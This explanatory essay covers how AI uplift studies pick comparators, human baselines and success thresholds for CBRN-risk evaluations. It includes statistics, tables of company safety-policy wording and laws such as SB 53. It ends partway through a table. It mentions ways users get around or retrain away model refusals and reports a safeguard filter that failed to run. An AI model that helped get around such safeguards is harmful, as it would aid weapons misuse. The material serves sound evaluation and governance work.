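# Choosing human baselines and success thresholds in AI uplift studies

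## What an uplift claim compares

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can achieve. Researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Economists use the method to find out whether AI makes programmers or office staff more productive. AI developers and governments use it to find out whether a model would enable someone to build a weapon or break into a computer network when they would otherwise have failed. The answer can affect whether a company releases a model, and with what safeguards.

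Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes what people achieve, compared with a stated alternative. That alternative, called the comparator, might be no tools at all, internet search, or an older model. The participants who work under it are the control group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual arrangement in its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations as a treatment group with frontier AI and a control group with only other resources.

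The meaning of "uplift" varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a RAND paper that counts any gain in human performance as uplift with a UK government institute that ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it to mean improvement from one model version to the next. The word also presumes a gain, though the effect can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" a misnomer because some trials find no improvement.

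### The model alone and the model in someone's hands

Most tests of AI models involve no human participants. A benchmark measures how well a model answers a fixed set of questions on its own. A high score does not imply uplift, because the user may not know what to ask, may fail to tell a good answer from a bad one, or may already have the same information from a textbook.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend measuring three conditions: people alone (with ordinary tools such as web search), the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose people alone succeed 10% of the time, the model alone 40%, and people with the model 30%. The model has tripled its users' success rate, yet they do worse with it than it does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the joint result by the better of the two solo results, which here gives 30/40, or 0.75.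 Anything below 1 means that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. An evaluator who ran only the two human groups would see the gain but not that users were lowering the model's success rate. The same model could produce more uplift as users learned to use it better.

### The five parts of an uplift claim

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "doubles novices' ability to troubleshoot laboratory work". Nobody could check that sentence or act on it. A usable version, equally invented, would run as follows. Among science graduates with no laboratory training, one working day's access to the model raised the share who wrote a troubleshooting plan free of critical failures from 10% to 20%, compared with similar graduates who had internet search only. The developer had decided beforehand that a rise of 15 percentage points would call for stronger safeguards. (A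 critical failure is an error that would by itself make the whole attempt fail.)

An uplift claim is specific to the model and its version, the people, the task, the comparator, the endpoint, and the rule for deciding whether a difference is meaningful.

The choice of participants matters because the same model may help a beginner a lot but not help a specialist who already knows the answers. Their skill with AI matters too. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months' practice.

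The task is nearly always a stand-in, since no one can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. It also covers only some of the routes to the harm. Another of those interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

A missing comparator is easy to overlook because people in the control condition always have some technology already. Before AI coding assistants, programmers had editors that completed words and lines for them, so programmers working "without the assistant" still had some automated help. As Paskov and colleagues put it, control conditions are relative to a reference point, and readers misinterpret the estimate when the study doesn't state that point.

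The endpoint is the outcome a study uses to decide success, such as finishing a whole workflow or reaching a score on a rubric. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends deriving the endpoint from an explicit risk model, which describes who might do what harm and where they would get stuck. Researchers also need to choose the endpoint before they see the data, because readers learn very little if a team measures eight outcomes and reports only the two that changed.

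The part most often missing from an uplift claim is the rule for how large an effect must be to matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, notes that one policy sets its threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material". Even the model sentence for reporting a result in the *Principles and Guidelines* has slots for the population, the task, the AI condition, the size of the effect, the outcome, the counterfactual and the period, but none for how large an effect would matter. A separate guideline in the same work recommends that researchers decide this in advance.

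### Control groups and human baselines

A control group in an uplift study does the same task as the assisted group, over the same period and under the same instructions, and the only planned difference is the model. A human baseline is a recorded score of people working without the model, which evaluators keep fixed and compare with the results of one model after another. Paskov and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. In their account, controls identify a causal effect within a study, while baselines help readers compare results across studies or over time.

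*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish how many people took the test, what qualified them and how the developer recruited them. In their hypothetical example, 15 experts average 62%, with an uncertainty range of about 52% to 72%. A model that scored 65% would not clearly have beaten those experts.

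If a sound study finds that novices with access to a model outperform a control group, that access caused the gain. If a model outscores an expert baseline, the result only describes the model working alone, and the evaluator still has to argue that a novice could get that knowledge from the model and use it. An evaluator can also reuse last year's control group as a baseline for this year's model, which avoids recruiting a new one. But last year's participants may differ from this year's in skill, motivation or familiarity with AI, and any of those differences could produce the gap in scores.

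"Baseline" can also have a third common meaning, a measurement of the same participants before they receive the model. As the *Principles and Guidelines* warn, this measurement cannot replace a control group, because people improve with practice whether or not they have AI.

### Capability thresholds and evaluation thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of ability, named in a safety policy or law, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One example is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Evaluators can't observe this directly in an experiment, so they use an evaluation threshold, which is the score or effect size in one test that they take as a sign that a model has or has not reached the capability threshold. In the invented claim above, the evaluation threshold was a rise of 15 percentage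 points.

Turning a policy's wording into a numerical test threshold takes judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says that one of the hardest parts of such work is deciding what level of performance would meaningfully lower the barriers to harm, beyond what people could manage anyway. Two developers with identical policy wording could therefore set quite different thresholds.

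A single test may also need two thresholds. Evaluators judge the capability absent if the score is below the rule-out threshold and present if it is above the rule-in threshold, while a score between the two is inconclusive. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the rule-out threshold with a multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. The test is much easier than providing real laboratory help, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. For the same reason, their example report treats a score of 60% or above as weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing. They also ask developers to disclose whether they chose the threshold before or after seeing the score.

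### Ten successes against twenty

The invented trial has 100 people in each group. Ten succeed in the group with only internet search, and 20 succeed in the group that also has the model. Several descriptions of this result are accurate.

| Description | Calculation | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute uplift of 10 percentage points | 20% − 10% | A moderate gain, short of the developer's 15-point line |
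| Uplift ratio of 2 | 20% ÷ 10% | Alarming: the model doubles success |
| 80 failures in 100 with the model | 100 − 20 | Reassuring: most people still cannot do it |

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks scored in different ways. But it hides the starting point. A rise from 1 success to 2 is also a doubling, while a rise from 40 to 50 is the same ten points but a ratio of only 1.25. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues say this result calls for the highest scrutiny, because the model has made someone capable who was not before. That is a reasonable prompt to look closer, but one success in 100 against none would also give an infinite ratio, and luck could easily produce that.

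Which description matters most depends on the threat. If 1,000 people attempted the task, a ten-point increase would mean about 100 more successes. If three people attempted it, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The 80 failures are reassuring only if people who fail can't try again. Someone who could try five times, with the same independent chance each time, would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once without the model and a 67% chance with it.

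### How much of the difference could be luck

A difference between the groups does not by itself show that the model caused it. If participants had chosen their own group, the keener and more technically skilled might have picked the AI, and they would have done better even without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. If both groups then keep to their conditions and few people drop out, the remaining explanations for a gap are the model and chance, and statistical tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

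A confidence interval is a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For 10 against 20 successes, the usual formula gives an interval for the absolute uplift from 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points, so the model might do anything from almost nothing to nearly tripling the success rate. The interval also contains the developer's threshold of 15 points, so the trial has not shown that the true gain is below the threshold, even though the measured gain was.

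A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, not the probability that the model is harmless. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. In this example, one common test gives 0.048, and another that is more cautious with small numbers gives about 0.07. Whether the result from the same 200 people counts as significant therefore depends on which test is used, a choice most readers would never notice.

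Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the model raised success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time. A trial of 200 people is also large for this field. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Split into two equal groups, a trial of that size would detect the same increase about 30% of the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory trials with eight and ten participants.

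Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical test should be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, at the ordinary 0.05 significance level. Detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20% would then take about 330 people in each group. The *Principles and Guidelines* set a stricter level of 0.005 for novel claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. With the same power, that takes about 500 people in each group. For a decision about weapons risk, the argument about missing dangerous models seems stronger. The stricter level suits a claim that AI improves office work, where a false positive is the main concern. In a small misuse trial, it would make real uplift harder to detect. With 100 people in each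 group, power to detect the same difference would fall to about 20%.

An effect is practically significant if it is large enough to change a decision, whether or not it is statistically significant. With 10,000 people in each group, a rise from 10% to 11% would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but might be too small to change any decision. In a trial with ten people in each group, successes could quadruple from one without the model to four with it, but the p-value would be about 0.3, so a developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant uplift.

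## What safety policies and laws ask the evaluator to show

An evaluator planning an uplift study usually starts from a sentence in a company's safety policy or a law, and has to turn it into a question with participants, a comparator, an endpoint and a number for the size of the effect. Most company policies describe the participants and the harm in rough terms. Fewer specify a comparator, and none of the company policies discussed below gives a number for the size of the effect.

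The table covers chemical and biological weapons and, for Amazon, radiological and nuclear weapons too (together, CBRN). Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, and OpenAI's from the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon is as of May 2025 and comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*.

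| Threshold | Who gets the help | Comparator | Harm | Size of help | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated | Obtaining and deploying weapons with serious catastrophic potential | "Significantly help" | Comparator, size |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Novel weapons with effects like COVID-19's or worse | Replaces a world-leading specialist | How to test for replacement |
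| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating known threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Size |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | None stated | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a full production cycle without human intervention | "Enable" | Comparator |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | None stated | A mass casualty event | "Significantly assist", "substantial increase" | Comparator, skill, size |
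| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Public research and tools | Success at complex laboratory workflows | "Sufficient" capabilities, "consistently" used | Success rate |
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other public research or tools | Producing and deploying a CBRN weapon | "Material uplift", "reliably" | Size, success rate |

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic previously called its thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for any model that reached CBRN-3, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4. The newer labels in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model, are CB-1 and CB-2, which leave out radiological and nuclear weapons.

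In 2025 Anthropic told evaluators fairly specifically what to compare for novices: what attackers could achieve with full access to the model, and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers would have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. The July 2026 entry for CB-1 contains none of this. The year 2023 now appears only in a footnote to CB-2, where it refers to AI models, not online resources. Evaluators testing for CB-1 therefore have to choose a comparator themselves, and two careful evaluators could choose differently.

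CB-2 changed more. The old wording concerned a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic now asks whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to do the whole job, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. This is an improvement in principle, because it replaces a vague quantity with a yes-or-no question. But no one could ethically run the whole job as a trial, so the evaluator has to infer the answer from tests of its parts.

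The threshold for harm has also dropped. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described novel weapons with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 was enough to meet the threshold.

### OpenAI's comparison with 2021

Of the five developers, OpenAI names the most explicit comparator. Its High threshold concerns help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this comparator excludes the chatbots most people now use.

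The 2021 date was still part of OpenAI's approach in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework that month as the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious risks, when it announced a separate document on legal compliance. In August it announced a revision of the framework, which may change the date. The year also varies within the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, quotes a threshold for AI self-improvement that compares OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline.

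A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved. An uplift study is relevant only to the first condition. For the second, the evaluator has to test the model alone, so a control group would have no role.

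### Increases and levels

Google DeepMind's phrase "low-resourced actor" refers to money and equipment, not training, so it includes a qualified biologist working with cheap equipment. An evaluator who recruited only novices would therefore be testing a narrower claim than the one in the policy.

Meta's wording describes a level of performance that people reach, while most of the others describe an increase. In the earlier invented trial, success doubled from 10% to 20%, but an assisted group that fails 80% of the time does not execute the task "consistently". If the control group had instead succeeded 85% of the time and the assisted group 88%, the assisted group would have performed consistently, but the model would have added very little. Meta also compares the result with public research and tools, so the evaluator has to report both the level and the increase.

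Amazon requires both that the uplift be "material" and that the non-expert succeed "reliably". In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights turned phrases like these into separate criteria. For biology, a "non-expert" had to have passed at least one relevant college-level course without completing a degree in the field. "Publicly available tools" meant internet access through a traditional search engine. "Expert-level instruction" meant teaching comparable to that of someone with a relevant PhD and experience explaining technical subjects to non-experts. The attack scenarios had to aim for at least 100 casualties.

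Even this careful translation is incomplete, because its reliability criterion requires success "across users with a given frequency" but the definition does not specify the frequency.

### Significant, meaningful, material

Most of the company policies that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed qualify uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges in its brief that developers must therefore use their own judgement about how much uplift is acceptable, and that this makes results hard to compare between companies. It suggests that the industry agree on a definition.

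The three words have no agreed order, so an evaluator cannot tell from the policies whether "meaningful" help is more or less than "significant" help. Microsoft comes closest to a scale, with "some assistance" at its Medium level, "meaningful uplift" at High, and either "meaningful uplift" or "significantly lowers the barriers" at Critical. But the person and the weapon also change between levels. Meaningful uplift to someone with a science degree who is developing a known threat counts as High, while significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person counts as Critical. Because the levels rank combinations of person, weapon and help, an evaluator cannot derive a minimum effect size from them.

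The word "significantly" can also confuse readers, who may take it in the statistical sense. The Amazon study avoids this confusion by interpreting "material" as both statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as "meaningful", and an underpowered trial can miss statistical significance even when the model helps a great deal.

The numbers that fill this gap, such as the 2.8-fold and 5-fold lines Anthropic has used, are evaluation thresholds, which a company can change without changing the text of its policy.

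### Four types of threshold

All these texts describe danger in terms of what a model can do or what a person could do with it. The Frontier Model Forum describes four ways to set a threshold, each with a different weakness.

A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model. Developers can measure that computation fairly easily and apply the threshold before training, but it is a poor guide to danger because more computation does not always mean more risk. A risk threshold specifies an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. These are the quantities people care about, but nobody can estimate them reliably for biological attacks.

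Capability thresholds fall between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, and companies use them most often for biology. An ability is easier to measure than a risk, and it predicts harm better than computing power does. It is still an indirect measure of risk, because a model can have a dangerous ability that nobody uses.

An outcome-based threshold starts from a particular threat scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and the evaluator asks how much the model contributes to it. This ties the test to a real harm, but realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to write. Meta takes this approach.

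An uplift study suits capability and outcome-based thresholds. It can't show alone whether a model crosses a risk threshold, because expected harm also depends on how many people try to cause it, how often they try, and whether someone stops them. A developer that set a limit on annual deaths would need to estimate all three, and the uncertainty about the number of attackers could easily be much larger than the uncertainty from the trial.

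For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum treats its consensus threshold for non-experts mainly as a trigger for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Someone with excellent instructions may still lack a laboratory or materials. The Forum also advises against relying on a single test and admits it is unclear which combination of evidence would be enough.

### What the laws fix

Anthropic (2026) notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have begun to require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This duty to publish does not specify a test for evaluators to run.

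California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines the harm more exactly than the company policies do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One listed route is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law also has something close to a comparator, because it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It sets no baseline year, so the body of public information grows over time. The exclusion applies only to information, so it covers a model that repeats a textbook but may not cover one that finds the mistake in a user's plan.

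SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but they choose the thresholds themselves, including how large an effect must be to meet them.

The EU Code, published in July 2025, is somewhat more specific about the form thresholds should take. Developers that sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, or to justify other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. Each signatory decides where its tiers begin. The Code's description of CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, again without defining "significantly".

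Companies have responded with separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework California requires and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Anthropic has a similar document, and warns that its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, not as any statute defines it. An evaluator may therefore need to report one result against two definitions of harm. A scenario with 60 deaths would count under California's definition but not under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

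### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule was that if it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and upgrade the safeguards. In principle, an outsider could check whether Anthropic had followed this rule by looking for either an upgrade or convincing evidence that the model was far enough below the threshold.

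More and more results were uncertain. Anthropic writes that it found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic also had this difficulty outside biology. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said on the policy's update page that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like.

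Anthropic had reasons besides measurement for changing its policy. It argued that some safeguards for higher levels would be impossible without collective action, and that a company that paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, instead of fixed lists of safeguards for future models.

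The thresholds remain, but less depends on them. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report covers capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk, and includes a view on whether a threshold has been crossed. In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones low "but with substantial uncertainty". These ratings describe the risk after safeguards, so a reader can't infer the amount of uplift from them. A very helpful model with strong filters could get the same rating as a less helpful one with weak filters.

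The reports also use other developers' models as a comparator. Anthropic distinguishes the risk its systems add, given what other developers' systems already pose, from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The added risk can be small simply because a rival already sells an equally helpful model. If Anthropic relies partly on its added risk being small while the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how it compares with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

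A Risk Report can expose failures that no capability test would find, however well it measured the model's uplift. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months.

Developers can also strengthen safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. On its transparency pages, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, does not reach its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The company still gave it broader safeguards, but kept the narrower ones for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it judged much less capable in this area. That seems sensible, but an outsider can't predict or check the choice from the published threshold, since both models are below it.

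The main loss is that outsiders have less to hold the company to. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy ultimately decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the oversight trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. Reaching CB-2 would not trigger a review by itself. The yearly third-party audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

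Outside reviewers can still test the reasoning when they get access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence in the February report, but objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up in AI research before full automation. On weapons, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examined the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, criticizes the evaluations because fewer than ten experts may have taken part and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Such criticism can show that a conclusion is poorly supported, but not that Anthropic broke a rule, because the policy sets no minimum number of experts.

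Deadlines are easier to enforce. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its own deadline after it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The argument depends on whether the announcement counted as a public deployment, which outsiders can debate using published documents.

The change also affects how much human evidence evaluators will collect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1. Anthropic treats the model as if it does, and adds that the exact answer matters less once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, it used only automated tests in this area, with no human participants.

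## Choosing what the comparison group may use

Company policies and laws mostly leave the comparator unspecified or describe it in a phrase, so the evaluator must decide what the control group may use. That decision can change the result more than the model does. Suppose people with a new model and the internet average 60 on a 100-point planning test, and the evaluator runs three control groups.

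| Control group may use | Control score | Absolute uplift | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| The internet | 25 | 35 | 2.4 |
| The internet and last year's model | 50 | 10 | 1.2 |

All three ratios are correct, so the developer could truthfully announce that people score six times as high with the model, or only 20% higher. The sixfold increase is the product of three steps. Internet access multiplies the score by 2.5, last year's model doubles it, and the new model raises it by another factor of 1.2. Anyone who quotes 6 as the new model's uplift credits it with gains that came from the internet and last year's model.

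The choice of comparison group also limits how large the ratio can get. If the control group averages 50 out of 100, the group using the model can score at most twice as high, so no model could reach a developer's 2.8-fold threshold on this test.

The required sample size also depends on what the comparison group may use. If the scores were success rates, a trial with 95% power at the usual 0.05 significance level would need fewer than 20 people per group to detect the difference if the comparison group had no tools, about 45 if it had the internet, and about 640 if it had last year's model. With 100 people per group, a trial against last year's model would fail to detect the difference about 70% of the time.

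Trials vary widely in what they let the control group use. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, held 16 interviews with people who had run trials in biology, cybersecurity, medicine, software and other fields. Some of those trials limited the control group to basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others gave it a human expert or different software. The interviewees found the choice hard because people add a language model to all the tools they already use, rather than replacing one of them. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the study offers little evidence about how AI developers choose.

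### No tools, simple rules and ordinary software

A control group with no tools works from memory. Its score is a useful check on the task, because if people without help already average 55, the task is too easy to show much uplift. This kind of control group also suits the rare case in which real users would have nothing to consult besides the AI. For a decision about misuse, it nearly always exaggerates uplift, since anyone planning an attack can use a search engine.

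A heuristic baseline is the score of a simple rule or an existing non-AI program. Suppose participants judge whether each of 100 laboratory plans would work, and 80 would not. Someone who marks every plan "fails" gets 80 right without reading any of them. If people without the model get 60 right and people with it get 78, a two-group trial shows a gain of 18 points, but the rule beats both groups. The evaluator should then change the scoring, perhaps by counting how many of the 20 workable plans people find. Checking for such a rule takes almost no effort and is worth doing on any task where one answer is much more common than the others.

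When people would otherwise do the job with existing software, that software is the natural comparator. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the position that an organisation should compare a new AI system with the process it replaces before deploying it. It also points out that nobody may know the right answers for either system, especially where people have long assumed that the old one was safe. A misuse trial has the further difficulty that attackers may not own the software or know how to run it. Comparing a model with an outdated program can also make the model look better than it is.

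The model may also come with a more convenient interface than the old program, and participants could do better for that reason alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same screen layout with the AI features switched off.

### The internet today

Studies of weapons and hacking usually use internet search as the baseline, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This baseline suits a policy or law that excludes public information, because the comparison measures what the model adds to what a motivated person could find online without it.

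"Internet only" can mean several things. A control group with a university library login can read journals that most people would have to pay for. A participant who may post on a specialist forum could get an answer from someone with a PhD, which makes the comparator partly a human expert. Searching and reading are slow, so a two-hour limit also hurts the control group more than the assisted group. Some of the measured uplift is therefore time saved, which would help an attacker with a year to spare less.

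The internet also changes from year to year. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues cite a definition of uplift as a model's effect relative to "status quo tools" such as internet search. Search engines now show AI-written answers above the ordinary results, so the status quo already includes some AI. If an evaluator repeated the same trial every year with an equally capable model, the measured uplift would probably shrink, because the internet-only control group would be getting more help.

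### The internet of a fixed year

An evaluator can stop this drift by fixing the comparator at a date, as OpenAI does with 2021. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline and gives 2023-level technology as an example. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A protocol that sets the baseline at 2023 also has to state whether the control group may use that year's chatbots.

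Researchers can only approximate the internet of 2021 for volunteers. They can block AI services, limit searches to pages with older dates and supply archived copies, but page dates are often wrong and archived links break. These obstacles slow the control group in ways that people in 2021 did not experience, which lowers its score and inflates the measured uplift. Participants also bring what they have learned since 2021, some of it from chatbots, which raises the control score and reduces the measured uplift. Evaluators cannot easily tell which error is larger.

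Reusing scores from that year avoids the reconstruction but has the weaknesses of any old baseline. Researchers can also estimate the no-AI case without participants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into parameters and estimates each one as it would be without language models. These estimates draw on how often such events have happened, case histories, incident reports, and at least one full review by a specialist in that risk. The parameters are then estimated again with AI in the scenario. This method should work better for cyberattacks, where there are many incidents to count, than for biological attacks, where there are few.

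Even a perfect reconstruction of earlier tools would not describe the choices people have now. If the control group scores 25 with the tools of 2021 and the assisted group scores 60, the 35-point difference includes the help people could already get from other companies' models, so withholding the new model would not remove the full 35 points.

### AI models already available

A control group that can use the internet and existing AI models shows what releasing a new model would change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison for models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. If an open-weight model only provides what people can already easily get elsewhere, it adds very little risk. The framework also notes that most current evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

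The evaluator has to decide which existing model the control group gets, and in what form. Suppose people score 50 using last year's model without safeguards, but only 30 using the public version, because it refuses many requests. If the assisted group scores 60 using the new model without safeguards, the ratio is 1.2 against the unrestricted old model and 2 against the public one. The ratio of 2 is partly due to the old model's refusals, so it overstates how much more capable the new model is.

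The fair comparison depends on what attackers can obtain. For a closed model, that normally means the public service and any known ways to get around its refusals. For an open-weight model, it means the version without safeguards, since users can retrain the model to weaken them. A comparison made on release day may not last, because users may later retrain the new model to be more helpful to an attacker than the version the evaluator tested.

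People who score 60 with the new model and 50 with the old one are doing quite well with either. If an evaluator reports only that the new model adds little, readers won't learn that the old one may already be dangerous.

### Help from a human expert

Some thresholds concern whether a model can replace a specialist, and for these the control group can work with a human adviser. If the control group scores 80 and the model-assisted group scores 60, the ratio of assisted to control scores is 0.75. This looks reassuring because the model helped less than the expert did.

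That reading would be a mistake for most threats, because few people planning an attack can find an expert willing to help, while anyone with an account can consult a model at any hour. A more useful calculation measures both gains from the internet-only score of 25. The expert adds 55 points and the model adds 35, so the model provides about 64% of the benefit of having an expert.

The result depends heavily on the adviser. A leading specialist who spends an hour with each participant could be less useful than a competent graduate who is available all week. The protocol should therefore state the adviser's qualifications and hours, and whether the adviser may do the work or only answer questions.

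### The dispute over marginal risk

Whether to compare a new model with existing ones is a policy decision as well as a trial design decision, because it determines whether a model can count as dangerous when the public already has a similar one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made an early case for assessing risk by comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define the marginal risk of open models as how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or earlier technologies such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They thought the marginal risk was low where earlier technology already offered evidence, as with automated tools for finding security flaws, although that judgement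 reflects the models of early 2024.

One argument for assessing marginal risk is that a release decision can control only the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do. If a company withholds a model and attackers switch to an equally helpful one, the company has prevented nothing, and its legitimate users have lost a useful product. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give much evidence of their overall probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accept marginal risk as a generally sensible approach for these reasons, although they object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

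*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise recommends basing thresholds on the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but says the increase must be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper leaves open whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may include its own.

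Critics reply that small increases in uplift accumulate. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards at an uplift ratio of 2 and releases five models, each 1.3 times as helpful as the last.

| Release | Ratio to the previous comparator | Ratio to the starting comparator |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 1.3 | 3.7 |

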